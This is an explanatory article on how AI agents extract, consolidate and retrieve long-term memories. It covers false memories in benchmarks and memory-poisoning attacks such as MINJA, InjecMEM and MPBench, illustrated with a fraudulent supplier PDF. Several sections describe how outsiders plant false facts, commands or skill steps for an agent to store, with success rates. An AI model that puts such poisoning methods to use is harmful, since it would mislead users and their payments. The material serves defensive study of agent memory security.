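# Provenance and verification of automatically extracted memories in AI agents

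## How does an agent turn a conversation or document into a stored memory?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model reads input, chooses actions such as searching the web or sending an email, and carries them out through software tools. The model can read only what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it processes at one time, and this text does not automatically carry over when a session ends. Many agents therefore keep a memory store, which is a database or set of files that holds information between sessions. People can fill the store by hand, but in many agents a language model fills it through extraction, which means picking facts out of a conversation, document or tool output and writing each one down as a short entry.

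*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that suggests chicken for dinner to a user who said in the previous session that they were vegetarian. It argues that larger context windows only postpone this problem, because months of conversation outgrow any window and the relevant remark may be buried under hours of talk about programming. A short memory entry takes little space and is quick to find, but it is new text written by a model, and later sessions usually read it without the passage it came from.

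In a hypothetical case, an office worker receives a PDF from a supplier and asks an assistant to summarise it. Along with prices and delivery terms, the PDF gives a new bank account for future payments. The assistant mentions the account in its summary, which the worker reads before closing the chat. Afterwards, the memory store contains the entry "User pays this supplier at the new account".

### From input to use

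Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R): a store S, a write function W that turns the current context into a change to the store, and a retrieval function R that takes a query and returns some of the entries. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the same parts into two equations. Let U be the user's input, consisting of a query q and any attached material d. With S for the store, a session changes it to

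S′ = S ∪ W(U, S),

and in a later session, with new input U′, the language model G produces the answer

y = G(U′, R(U′, S′)).

The second equation does not include the first input U. U affects the later answer only through W(U, S), so the agent cannot use anything the write function dropped when it answers, unless the system also keeps the transcript and looks it up. In the supplier case, q is the request for a summary and d is the PDF.

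Mem0, built by Chhikara and colleagues, is a memory service that developers can rent or run themselves as open-source code. Its interface accepts a list of messages, each with a role (such as "user") and a content field. Further data, such as a label naming an onboarding form as the source, is optional and has to come from the developer's application.

Extraction rewrites the messages as facts. In Mem0's documentation, "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats", and "Let's use Postgres for this project" becomes "Project decision: use Postgres". By default, Mem0 stores the rewritten facts but no verbatim transcript, though a developer can turn off extraction and store the raw text.

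After this first write, consolidation merges, rewrites or summarises entries already in the store. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey by Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), treats the two steps separately. It defines a formation operator F, which takes the store and the new material; an evolution operator E, which merges duplicates, settles conflicts and discards entries of little use; and a retrieval operator R. E's only input is the store as F left it, so E has no access to the conversation unless the store holds raw text. A consolidation prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark for long-term memory, states that no dialogue accompanies the captured memories. It instructs the model to use only those memories as evidence, and not to assume any dialogue or fabricate further evidence. Even a model that follows these instructions perfectly will carry forward any extraction mistake, because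 it has no source to check the entries against.

Mem0 keeps the facts and their metadata in an ordinary SQL database, which serves as the source of truth. It puts embeddings into a second database for lookup. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. A third store can link entries about the same person or organisation.

Retrieval varies more between products. Pulipaka and colleagues test three methods: taking the K entries whose embeddings are closest to the query, having a separate model pick the relevant entries, and putting every entry into the context. Timing also differs between the two agents that Dash and colleagues compare, OpenClaw and HERMES. OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the model calls a search tool, whereas HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the standing text that precedes every conversation) at the start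 of each session. A model running in HERMES would therefore see the supplier entry even in sessions that had nothing to do with suppliers.

In the last step, the model reads the retrieved entries in its context alongside the worker's new request, and uses both to write an answer or call a tool. Dash and colleagues observe that current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking where an entry came from, and that the agent treats the entry as trusted knowledge.

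### Two designs: a tool call or a separate manager

The write function W can run in two places. In a tool-based design, the assistant calls a memory tool during the conversation. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model Claude checks a directory of memory files before it starts a task, and uses tool calls to create, read, update and delete files there. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, from April 2024, also wrote only during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July.

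In the other design, a separate memory manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep, while the assistant that talks to the user does not write any memories. Mem0 is the standard example, and the paper by Chhikara and colleagues describes its original two-phase procedure.

Mem0's extraction phase starts when a new pair of messages arrives, typically a user message and the assistant's reply. Mem0 builds a prompt from that pair, a running summary of the whole conversation, and several recent messages (ten in the paper's experiments). A language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments) then returns a set of candidate facts. It is meant to draw these facts only from the new pair and use the rest of the prompt as background.

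In the update phase, Mem0 fetches the ten existing entries most similar to each candidate ωᵢ and shows them to the model with the candidate. The model then picks one of four operations. ADD creates a new entry when the store has no equivalent, UPDATE adds complementary information to an existing entry, DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts, and NOOP leaves the store unchanged. No separate classifier or rule checks the choice. If the store already held the supplier's old account, a sentence derived from the PDF could remove it at this step.

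Mem0 has since dropped this step. *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (Mem0, 2026) reports that overwrites sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that later mattered. A single model call now extracts facts and adds them without changing existing ones, so old and new facts are both stored. According to Mem0's migration guide, retrieval is meant to rank the current fact first. (The union sign in the first equation above fits this version of Mem0 but not the old one, which could also delete.) Developers can still update or delete entries by explicit command. In the supplier case, add-only storage is an improvement because the old account survives and someone can notice the conflict, but it doesn't establish which account is right.

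The same release also changed how Mem0 treats the assistant's statements. The old algorithm often ignored them and kept to the user's. The new one stores statements by the assistant, such as a confirmation that it has booked a flight, "with equal weight". In Mem0's own tests on LongMemEval, a public benchmark, the score for recalling what the assistant had said earlier in a session rose from 46.4 to 98.2. But the assistant may be reporting its own action or paraphrasing a document that a stranger wrote. A summary of the supplier's PDF is a paraphrase, yet it reaches the manager under the assistant's role.

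Some other systems still update memories in place. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building and training memory systems, has an updater with four operations that closely match Mem0's old ones. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), a trained memory manager has tools to search, create, update and delete records. The update tool replaces a record's text and embedding but keeps its ID, so the text under a given ID may have changed several times. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a middle course, in which a newer fact supersedes an older one in search results but the service keeps the old version.

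OpenAI has also moved ChatGPT towards background processing. In April 2025 it added a process called dreaming, which curates memories from the chat history without the user asking it to remember anything. The 2026 version builds the whole memory system on this process. In one of OpenAI's examples, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" changes to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. By that description, the passage of time is enough to trigger the rewrite, even if the user never confirmed the trip.

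The design affects what a safeguard can inspect. A model that calls a memory tool mid-conversation has the PDF in its context when it writes the memory. A manager receives what the application sends it, which may be only the chat turns. Pulipaka and colleagues add that a manager such as Mem0 runs asynchronously, after the system has already taken in any hostile content.

### What sets off a write

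In either design, something has to trigger a write. Dash and colleagues sort writes into four write channels, according to what triggers them and what determines their content.

| Write channel | Trigger | What determines the content | How the supplier's account could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A direct command to remember something | The command itself | The worker types "remember the new account" |
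| Standing policy in the system prompt | Any incoming content that the model judges to fit the policy | The model's judgement under the policy | The model finds the account worth keeping while it summarises the PDF |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | The account survives when the model condenses a long session |
| Completed task turned into a procedure | A new workflow, a recovered error, a correction by the user or a success | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The agent prepares a payment and saves the steps, account included |

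Only the first channel is a direct write, in which someone dictates the content. In the other three, the model infers what to store. Channels are defined by what triggers the write, not by what is stored, so a user who asks the agent to save its last task as a procedure is using the first channel. Standing policies tend to be vague. In the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues examined, the policy amounts to saving relevant or important information, which would include a change of bank details.

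### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues distinguish three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as preferences and policies. Experience memory records past actions and their results. Procedural memory holds instructions that the agent loads and follows for matching tasks. They credit this division to a survey by Hu and colleagues, but the third category in that survey is working memory, the information an agent handles during a single task. Terminology is not settled. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses four terms from psychology (working, episodic, semantic and procedural). In its example of an agent that handles returned goods, procedural memory holds a script of the steps, semantic memory holds the returns policy, episodic memory holds what happened with this customer, and working memory holds the live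 conversation.

The distinction matters because a factual entry informs the model's reasoning, whereas a procedure directs what the agent does next. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) notes that developers increasingly keep procedures as "skills", files that people can read, version and share. This makes procedures easier to inspect. The supplier entry is hard to classify because it has the form of a fact about the user, describes a past practice, and is likely to be used only to fill in a payment.

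### Prompt injection, and why a stored entry outlasts it

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Nothing in the structure of that sequence reliably separates commands from material the model should only read. Prompt injection exploits this with text that the model treats as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places it in a web page, email or document that the agent will read on someone else's behalf. Without a memory store, the damage normally stays within the session, because the hostile text must be in the context each time it is to have an effect. With a store, the text only has to be saved once, and retrieval will bring the entry back whenever a related request comes up, even if the original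 document is gone. The document doesn't have to contain a command, since a false bank account number in an ordinary sentence can be extracted and stored like any other fact.

### Provenance, verification and truth

Provenance, verification and truth are separate issues for any entry, and a system that handles one can easily seem to have handled all three. Provenance is the record of the entry's source, speaker, channel and time, and of the steps that produced it. Verification is the check that this source supports the entry. Truth is whether the entry describes the world accurately.

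Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that lets developers see which agent and session a memory came from. In the supplier case, the worker's request and the PDF belong to the same session, so knowing the session would not tell developers which of the two the memory came from. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each stored lesson to its source evidence so that the agent can verify the lesson during a later task. Neither system can establish on its own that a memory is true. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) describes factual memory, read directly from sources, as "true unless the source changes", but this holds only if the source was right to begin with.

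Suppose the store had kept the sentence "A PDF from the supplier, received on 3 March, gives a new account for payments". The entry would have good provenance and pass a check against the PDF, but the account could still belong to a fraudster who sent the PDF. An entry could also give the supplier's real account but have no record of its origin, so nobody could show why it is true.

The actual entry, "User pays this supplier at the new account", fails earlier, at verification. The PDF asks for payment to the new account but contains no evidence that the user pays there. The worker asked only for a summary and never confirmed the change, and no payment has taken place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) warns of two changes that both occur here: untrusted outside content can enter memory as if the user had endorsed it, and a summariser authorised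 to write to memory can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact. The entry omits the PDF, its sender and date, the assistant's intermediate summary, and the fact that another account was in use before. When the worker later types "pay the March invoice", the model finds an entry worded like an ordinary preference, such as "User prefers aisle seats".

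## What false memories arise without any attacker?

The supplier entry would be false even if the PDF were genuine, because the worker has never paid into the new account. Extraction models make mistakes like this in ordinary use, and any scheme for verifying memories has to catch them too. Most agent memory benchmarks provide little information about how common these mistakes are, because they only score the agent's answers to questions after a long conversation. A wrong answer could come from a bad entry, a missed update, a failed search or an error by the answering model.

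*HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores these steps separately. The benchmark, first released in November 2025, consists of long conversations between invented users and an AI assistant, with a list of the memories that a system should extract from each conversation.

### How HaluMem works

The conversations are based on 20 invented people, whose profiles Chen and colleagues drew from a public collection of personas and refined with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each person has a career, a health status, relationships, and six to eight preferences in areas such as food and music. A script changes these details over 10 to 20 years of simulated life, through promotions, illnesses and shifts of taste. Language models then turn each event into a conversation and a set of reference memories, short statements that a system should store.

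The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, which are false claims that resemble real memories. The assistant includes them in its replies and the user says nothing about them, so a system that stores one has recorded something the user never confirmed. In a related example from the paper, the assistant mentions the user's friends Linda and Mark, the user then talks about Linda and Joseph, and the system stores Mark.

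HaluMem-Medium has 30,073 turns of dialogue, 14,948 memories and 3,467 questions, with about 160,000 tokens of dialogue per user. HaluMem-Long adds unrelated material, such as maths problems, to the same conversations to bring them to about a million tokens per user. Eight human annotators checked 700 conversations, more than half of the Medium set, and judged 95.7% of the items they saw to be correct.

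A memory system receives the conversations in order and is scored immediately after each one. The extraction task compares the new entries with the reference memories. The updating task checks whether the system has replaced an old fact with the new one, for example when health has gone from good to poor. For question answering, the system retrieves 20 entries and GPT-4o writes an answer from them. GPT-4o also judges the results of all three tasks.

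Three of the extraction measures matter most here:

Recall = N_correct / N_should

Accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

False-memory resistance (FMR) = N_miss / N_D

Recall is the share of reference memories that the system stored correctly. In the accuracy formula, N is the number of entries the system wrote, and each s is the judge's score for one entry (1 if correct, 0 if unsupported). In the last formula, N_D is the number of distractors and N_miss is the number of distractors the system did not store, so a higher result is better.

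Suppose a chat between the office worker and the assistant contains five facts worth storing. The assistant also falsely remarks that the worker prefers to pay by card and that the Leeds office handles deliveries, and the worker doesn't react to either remark. The system stores six entries. Three match reference facts, one is correct but not among the five, one records the false card preference, and one contains a job title that nobody mentioned. Recall is 3/5, or 60%. If the judge gives the last two entries zero, accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. The system kept out one of the two distractors, so FMR is 1/2, or 50%.

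Papers often also report an F1 score, which can mislead. HaluMem's F1 combines recall with "target precision", the average score of only those entries that match a reference memory. In the example, target precision is 3/3 and F1 is 2 × 0.6 × 1 / (0.6 + 1), or 75%, the same as it would be without the invented job title.

FMR has the opposite weakness, since a system that stores nothing scores 100%. It only means something next to recall.

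### The baseline scores

Chen and colleagues tested Mem0 (also in a version that links entries in a graph), Memobase, MemOS, Supermemory and Zep. On HaluMem-Medium, all had an accuracy below 62%. MemOS stored 74% of the reference memories, while the others for which recall could be measured stored between 15% and 43%. False memory resistance (FMR) ranged from 45% for MemOS to 81% for Memobase, but Memobase had the lowest recall. Mem0's FMR was 57%, which means it stored more than four in ten of the assistant's unconfirmed claims. The test used the older version of Mem0. The newer one, which gives the assistant's statements equal weight, could well do worse.

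The padding in HaluMem-Long affected the systems differently. Mem0 wrote far fewer entries, so its recall fell to 3% and its FMR rose to 88%. Supermemory wrote 77,134 entries, more than three times as many as on HaluMem-Medium, although the padding adds no reference memories. Its accuracy fell from 61% to 30%.

Most systems updated memories poorly, largely because they had failed to extract the relevant information earlier. A system that never stored the user's old job has nothing to update when the user is promoted. Fewer than 2% of updates introduced a false statement, but Chen and colleagues warn that this low rate is not reassuring, because so few cases reached the update stage.

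### Have newer systems solved the problem?

Three papers report much better extraction. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemReader*, train two small models solely for memory extraction. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, present MOSAIC, which stores memories in a graph and checks new ones for conflicts with their neighbours. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, keep facts, events and procedures in separate stores. The table gives percentages on HaluMem-Medium. Higher is better in every column except the last, which shows the percentage of answers that contain wrong or made-up information.

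| System | Recall | Accuracy | FMR | Correct updates | Correct answers | Hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | not measured | 47.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
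| MemReader, smaller model | 88.4 | 95.7 | 33.8 | 82.7 | 59.5 | 28.4 |
| MemReader, larger model | 96.6 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 94.6 | 57.0 | 28.7 |
| MOSAIC | 83.9 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 73.1 | 10.2 |
| MemGuard | 90.5 | 89.5 | not reported | 70.8 | 59.5 | 16.3 |

MemReader's larger model can write an entry, search older memories, hold an incomplete statement back until more is known, or ignore the input. Its training penalises a wrong final decision to write more heavily than any other wrong decision. It has the best recall and the most correct updates in the table, but it also has the worst FMR. It kept out only 19% of the distractors, which means that it stored about four in five of the things the assistant said and the user never confirmed. Kang and colleagues mark FMR in their results as a measure where lower is better, the reverse of HaluMem's definition, and do not discuss it as a weakness.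 (The older systems' figures in that column are the same as HaluMem's, so the definition is presumably the same too.)

Despite their accurate extraction, both MemReader models also produce more hallucinated answers than MemOS (28–29% against 15%). Kang and colleagues suggest that retrieval and the answering model may be responsible. The stored distractors are another possible cause.

MOSAIC gives the most correct answers in the table. A language model compares each new memory with similar entries in the graph, and the system can then update the old entry, reject the new one or flag both for a person to review. Zhao and colleagues tested this check by inserting 50 errors into hypertension guidelines. MOSAIC detected 33, while the best other system detected 7. However, the check needs an older entry that conflicts with the new one, so a false claim about a new subject can pass.

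MOSAIC trails other systems elsewhere. On Medium, it makes fewer correct updates than MemOS, and 2.9% of its updates are wrong or made up, compared with at most 1.2% for the older systems, but its FMR there is better than that of every system except Memobase. On Long, its accuracy falls to 37%, compared with 46% for Mem0, and its FMR falls to 36%, compared with 88% for Mem0. The Long results combine two separate runs and include only 4,163 entries that match reference memories, compared with 21,375 on Medium. This smaller number is hard to reconcile with a recall that rose to 91%.

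The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, Kang and colleagues GPT-4.1-mini, and Ha and colleagues GPT-4.1. A more lenient judge would raise a system's scores even if the system stayed the same. The developers of each newer system also ran their own tests and compared the results with figures copied from HaluMem. Some of HaluMem's authors work at MemTensor, the company behind both MemOS and MemReader. Errors in the benchmark also start to matter for the highest scores, since a recall of 96.6% is higher than the share of items that the human annotators found correct.

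All the conversations are synthetic. Real users joke, change their minds mid-sentence and talk about their friends as well as themselves, and scripted personas probably do this less. The scores are therefore better evidence of which mistakes occur than of how often a deployed assistant makes them.

### What goes wrong when a memory is written?

MemGuard's developers sorted write-time errors into five classes. The examples below are illustrations from the definitions they gave the labelling model, not observed cases.

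| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing memory | The system never stores a relevant fact | A user says they have been vegetarian for ten years, and the store has nothing about diet |
| Abstraction error | The system stores a fact with details lost or distorted | A shellfish allergy that requires an EpiPen becomes a mild sensitivity |
| Update error | The system keeps an old fact after a newer one has replaced it | The user has moved from Berlin to Amsterdam, but the entry still gives Berlin |
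| Invented entry | Nothing in the conversation supports the entry | The store gives the user a senior job at Google, though no one mentioned a job |
| Over-extended inference | The system stores a weak inference as a fact | "Stressed at work lately" becomes an anxiety disorder |

The supplier entry belongs in the last class. This class is awkward for verification because a search for the source will find a related passage, here the account details in the PDF, and a careless check may accept it. An invented entry has no such passage. (Abstraction errors include the loss of hedges, which a later section covers along with the loss of sources.)

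To find out how much these errors matter, Ha and colleagues randomly sampled 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems gave on LoCoMo, an older benchmark of long conversations. They separated cases where the conversation contained the right answer from cases where it contained no answer and the system should have declined to give one. They then used GPT-5.2 to trace each error to writing the memory, retrieving it or composing the answer.

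When the system should have declined to answer, 97.7% of the errors came from writing memories. When the right answer was available, 63.8% of the errors came from retrieval. So the memory store was the main source of unsupported answers in this sample, but not of wrong answers in general.

The order of the checks may have inflated the 97.7%. For every answer that should not have existed, GPT-5.2 first looked for any stored entry that could plausibly have led to it, even a loosely related one. It considered retrieval, and then the answering model, only if it found no such entry. It would therefore attribute an answer with several causes to the store. Human reviewers agreed with 93% of the detailed labels, but they were checking labels produced by this procedure.

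### What MemGuard's remedy achieved

Ha and colleagues argue that many errors come from mixing memories that have different uses. In their example, a store holds both the fact that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma and the story of a friend who took it for a headache and felt better. If the system turns the story into a general claim that ibuprofen works for headaches, that claim may displace the warning when the user asks what to take.

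MemGuard splits a conversation into small entries and labels each as a fact, an event or a procedure. It stores the three types separately, so that a new event cannot overwrite a fact, and records links between related entries. A second pass over the conversation, called self-verification, looks for information that the first pass missed. It does not check whether the conversation supports the entries, a kind of check that a later section examines.

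MemGuard's accuracy on HaluMem-Medium was 89.5%, almost 28 percentage points above the best of the older systems. Part of that gap may come from the models, because MemGuard used GPT-4.1-mini to extract memories and the older systems used GPT-4o. When Ha and colleagues ran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a random fifth of the data, accuracy was 74.5%, which cuts the lead to about 13 points. Only 59.5% of answers were correct, a lower share than for MemOS. MemGuard also has no FMR score, so its resistance to unconfirmed claims by the assistant is unknown.

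On PerLTQA, another memory benchmark, separate stores on their own lowered the share of correct answers from 76.3% to 69.7%, apparently because they scattered related evidence. The full system, which chooses the stores to search and follows the links between entries, reached 79.4%. It takes almost 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with about 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

### Do errors die out or become entrenched?

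HaluMem tests how well a system turns conversations into memories. Many agents also store their own conclusions and read them back later, so one false entry can lead to others. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) studies this feedback loop in isolation and is by a different group from HaluMem's.

Each run started with a store of ten records about a single fact, such as a figure for an invented company. In the main experiment, nine of the ten records gave a false value that differed from the true one by a single digit. At every step, the model received eight records chosen at random, answered a plain question about the fact, and added its answer to the store. Nothing was deleted, so the store held 160 records after 150 steps.

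Five models each completed 44 runs. Of these 220 runs, 173 ended with a majority of false records, 39 ended with their false records largely cleared, and only 8 finished in between. Many of the runs with a false majority reached the maximum possible number of false records. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, 28 of the 44 runs ended with 159 false records and the one true record that had been there from the start. The study calls this outcome "capture".

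An average would hide this split, and so would a simple calculation of drift. Let f be the share of false records, n the number of records, and γ(f) the probability that the model's next answer is false. The expected change in f at each step is then roughly

(γ(f) − f) / n.

If 90% of the records are false but the model repeats the falsehood only 80% of the time, the false share of records, f, should fall on average. Four of the five models started with this kind of downward drift, yet each was still captured in 68% to 82% of its runs.

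The model's early answers made the difference between a mostly true store and a mostly false one. In two of the Gemma runs, seven of the first eight retrieved records were false. The final store was 6.9% false in the run where the model answered correctly, and 99.4% false in the run where it answered falsely. The study found that outcomes were usually settled within the first few steps, but could not derive why this happens so early.

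Stronger models were also captured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was captured in all 20 runs, although the researchers had predicted a rate below one half for models of that class. Prior knowledge gave some protection. With real facts from Wikidata, the models repeated a unanimous falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Personal memories probably get little of this protection, because a user's bank details or dinner preferences are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

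A memory store can still contain the correct record when at least half of its records are false. In a separate test on such stores, Chen and colleagues retrieved records and asked each question eight times. The share of cases with at least one correct answer in eight tries was 38 percentage points higher than the share answered correctly on a single try. An auditor therefore can't conclude from repeated wrong answers that the correct record is gone.

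These results depend on the setup. The store resembles Mem0's current add-only design, but the experiment retrieved records at random, which real products rarely do. When the researchers ranked records by embedding similarity instead, the capture rate fell by 50 percentage points in runs that began with one false record in ten, and rose by about 7 points in runs that began with nine in ten. They make no claim about how often capture happens in deployed agents.

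Adding 15 true records over the 150 steps reduced the capture rate most when all 15 came at the start. In the first 15 runs of each version, the capture rate was 20% with early additions, 33% with evenly spaced ones, 40% with late ones and 47% with none. These rates are uncertain because there were so few runs, but the order held in a larger test with 220 runs per version. This suggests that a correction helps more before the agent has built on the error.

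When most records were already false, a filter that admitted only answers consistent with the majority blocked corrections, and the stores of all five models ended about 99% false. Labeling each record with its source did not reduce capture either. The agent's own notes were about as reliable as the records it had read, so the labels gave the model no reason to prefer one value over the other.

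## How can an outsider get a false memory stored?

The errors in the last section happen by chance. A fraudster who sends the office worker a fake supplier's PDF needs one particular error, and needs it to end in a payment. Four things have to go right for that:

1. The agent writes something to memory while it handles the PDF.
2. The new entry includes the fraudster's account.
3. The entry comes up in a later session, when the worker asks to pay an invoice.
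4. The model uses the account, instead of ignoring it or checking with the worker.

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) measures writing, retrieval and use separately, because an attack can fail at any of these stages. A system may retrieve a memory that lost its harmful part when a model rewrote it, or it may store the harmful part intact but fail to retrieve it for the request that matters. Some papers count an attack as a success only if all four steps worked, and others count it if the first two did.

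### How much access does the attacker need?

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, assumes that the attacker can edit the memory database directly. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises early attacks as impractical because they require access either to the database or to the agent itself, which would require the user's login. The fraudster in the supplier case has neither kind of access.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user can carry out without access to the database. It targets agents that keep one memory for all their users, such as a hospital assistant for searching health records. The agent stores past queries and its responses, and later retrieves similar ones as worked examples. The attacker asks questions that lead the model to treat one patient's number as another's. Each question contains less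 of the misleading text than the one before, so the last stored records are short and plausible. A colleague who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data. MINJA's reported success rates were above 95% for injection and above 70% for the whole attack on most datasets.

Those rates came from nearly empty memories. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent with 50 variants of the misleading text. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When the agent started with six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 6.67% and 0%. On GPT-4o-mini, the correct records displaced the poisoned ones at retrieval. On Llama, the injection rate stayed close to 100%, but the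 model apparently followed the correct examples.

This small re-test used one pair of patients, one final question and two fairly weak models, and it provides little evidence about a memory with thousands of records. It still shows that MINJA's original rates describe a favourable case for the attacker. MINJA also fits personal assistants poorly, because an outsider normally can't chat with someone else's assistant. The MINJA paper argues, however, that separate memories for each user would not stop an attacker who poses as another user.

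*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the attack to a single message, but the attacker needs access to the weights of the model that the agent runs on. The message has two parts. One is ordinary text full of words from a chosen topic, such as health, which makes the memory system retrieve the record whenever someone asks about that topic. The other is a short string, computed from the model's gradients, that pushes the model towards a fixed output. Tian and colleagues optimised this string across many simulated contexts, because the attacker can't know what other memories will surround it or where in the prompt it will appear.

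On MemoryOS, a memory system that keeps the original text of conversations, the agent retrieved the poisoned record for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. When it did, it gave the attacker's output 76.6% of the time, so the attack worked for 35.6% of questions. On MemGPT, another memory system, the attack worked for 18.1%. The retrieval rate fell from about 61% for the first question on the topic to about 35% over the first fifty.

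A string optimised for a model with 7 billion parameters had no effect on the versions with 3 and 14 billion, although it still worked on a fine-tuned copy of the same model. The string also has to be stored word for word. Tian and colleagues designed it for systems that store original text, and leave open whether an attacker could adapt it to systems that rewrite messages first. Mem0's extraction would probably break the string, but a faithful rewrite would keep a false bank account stated in a plain sentence.

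### Why are agents open to attack through a document?

Like the supplier's fraudster, the attacker in most of the more recent studies can only put text where an agent will read it. *MemoryDojo*, a 2026 benchmark covered in a later section, places its false content in tool results, for example. In the threat model of Dash and colleagues, the outsider cannot see or edit the store, cannot write messages as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on. They identify nine weaknesses that still make an attack possible.

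| Level | Weakness | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions and data look alike | The model may obey a command to save something that comes from a document |
| Model | Poor attribution of sources | The model may give an outsider's claim the same weight as the user's |
| System prompt | Vague rules on what to save | Any claim that looks relevant qualifies |
| System prompt | Compaction without regard to source | The summary keeps the outsider's claim along with the user's |
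| Software | No check before a write | Whatever the model decides to save goes straight into the store |
| Software | One context for all sources | Text from any source can influence the decision to save |
| Software | Compaction that outsiders can trigger | A long document fills the context window while the false claim is still in it |
| Software | No check on new skills | A harmful step becomes part of a saved procedure |
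| Software | Skills that refine themselves | Every run without an error counts as evidence that the harmful step is right |

The weak attribution of sources matters most for provenance because it can make a rewritten claim appear to come from someone more trusted. The next section covers this problem, called provenance laundering.

Dash and colleagues then describe six classes of attack. Three of them leave a pattern in the text that a detector could look for:

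- **Explicit command insertion** puts an instruction to remember something into a document or web page.
- **Conditional command insertion** makes the instruction take effect only after the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.
- **Salience-driven compaction poisoning** repeats a claim in several places, so that the model treats it as important when it summarises the session.

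The other three contain no command and read like legitimate content:

- **Policy-conformant fact injection** presents a falsehood as ordinary information. The account number in the supplier's PDF belongs here.
- **False precedent insertion** describes a successful past task that never took place, in the format that the agent uses for its own experience.
- **Skill-procedure insertion** adds a harmful step to a task that the agent is likely to save as a skill.

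### What happened on OpenClaw and HERMES?

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark from these classes. It has 3,240 attack cases, with 600 for each class except skill-procedure insertion, which has 240. That class applies only to HERMES because OpenClaw does not turn completed tasks into skills. In each case, the agent carries out a task that exposes it to the attacker's text, for example in a file or an email. A judge model then checks whether the store contains the false memory. Next, a new session opens with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the memory.

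The paper's "attack success rate" measures only whether the false memory was stored. Its "retrieval success rate" is the share of stored memories that influenced the later session. The "Both" columns show the product of the two rates, which is the share of all cases in which the attack had its intended effect. All figures are percentages, and the averages are plain means of each column.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Then used | Both | HERMES: written | Then used | Both |
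|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Conditional command | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |
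| Average | 34.3 | 17.4 | 5.3 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 42.7 |

The paper's headline attack success rate of 50.46% is the mean of the two agents' write rates, and it is not a good estimate for either agent. If only attacks that influenced a later session count as successes, the average rate is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap comes from their design. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what it saves, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, a limit that hostile text easily reaches. It also copies its memory into every session, while OpenClaw has to search its own. The gap is widest for the supplier's kind of attack, where OpenClaw stored 8% of the false facts and HERMES stored 64.5%.

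These rates may not carry over to other models. The test also probably helped the agents by putting the attacker's text from email, Slack and web pages in a block labelled as external data, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. Agents in real use don't always get such a label.

### Why did prompt-injection defences miss some attacks?

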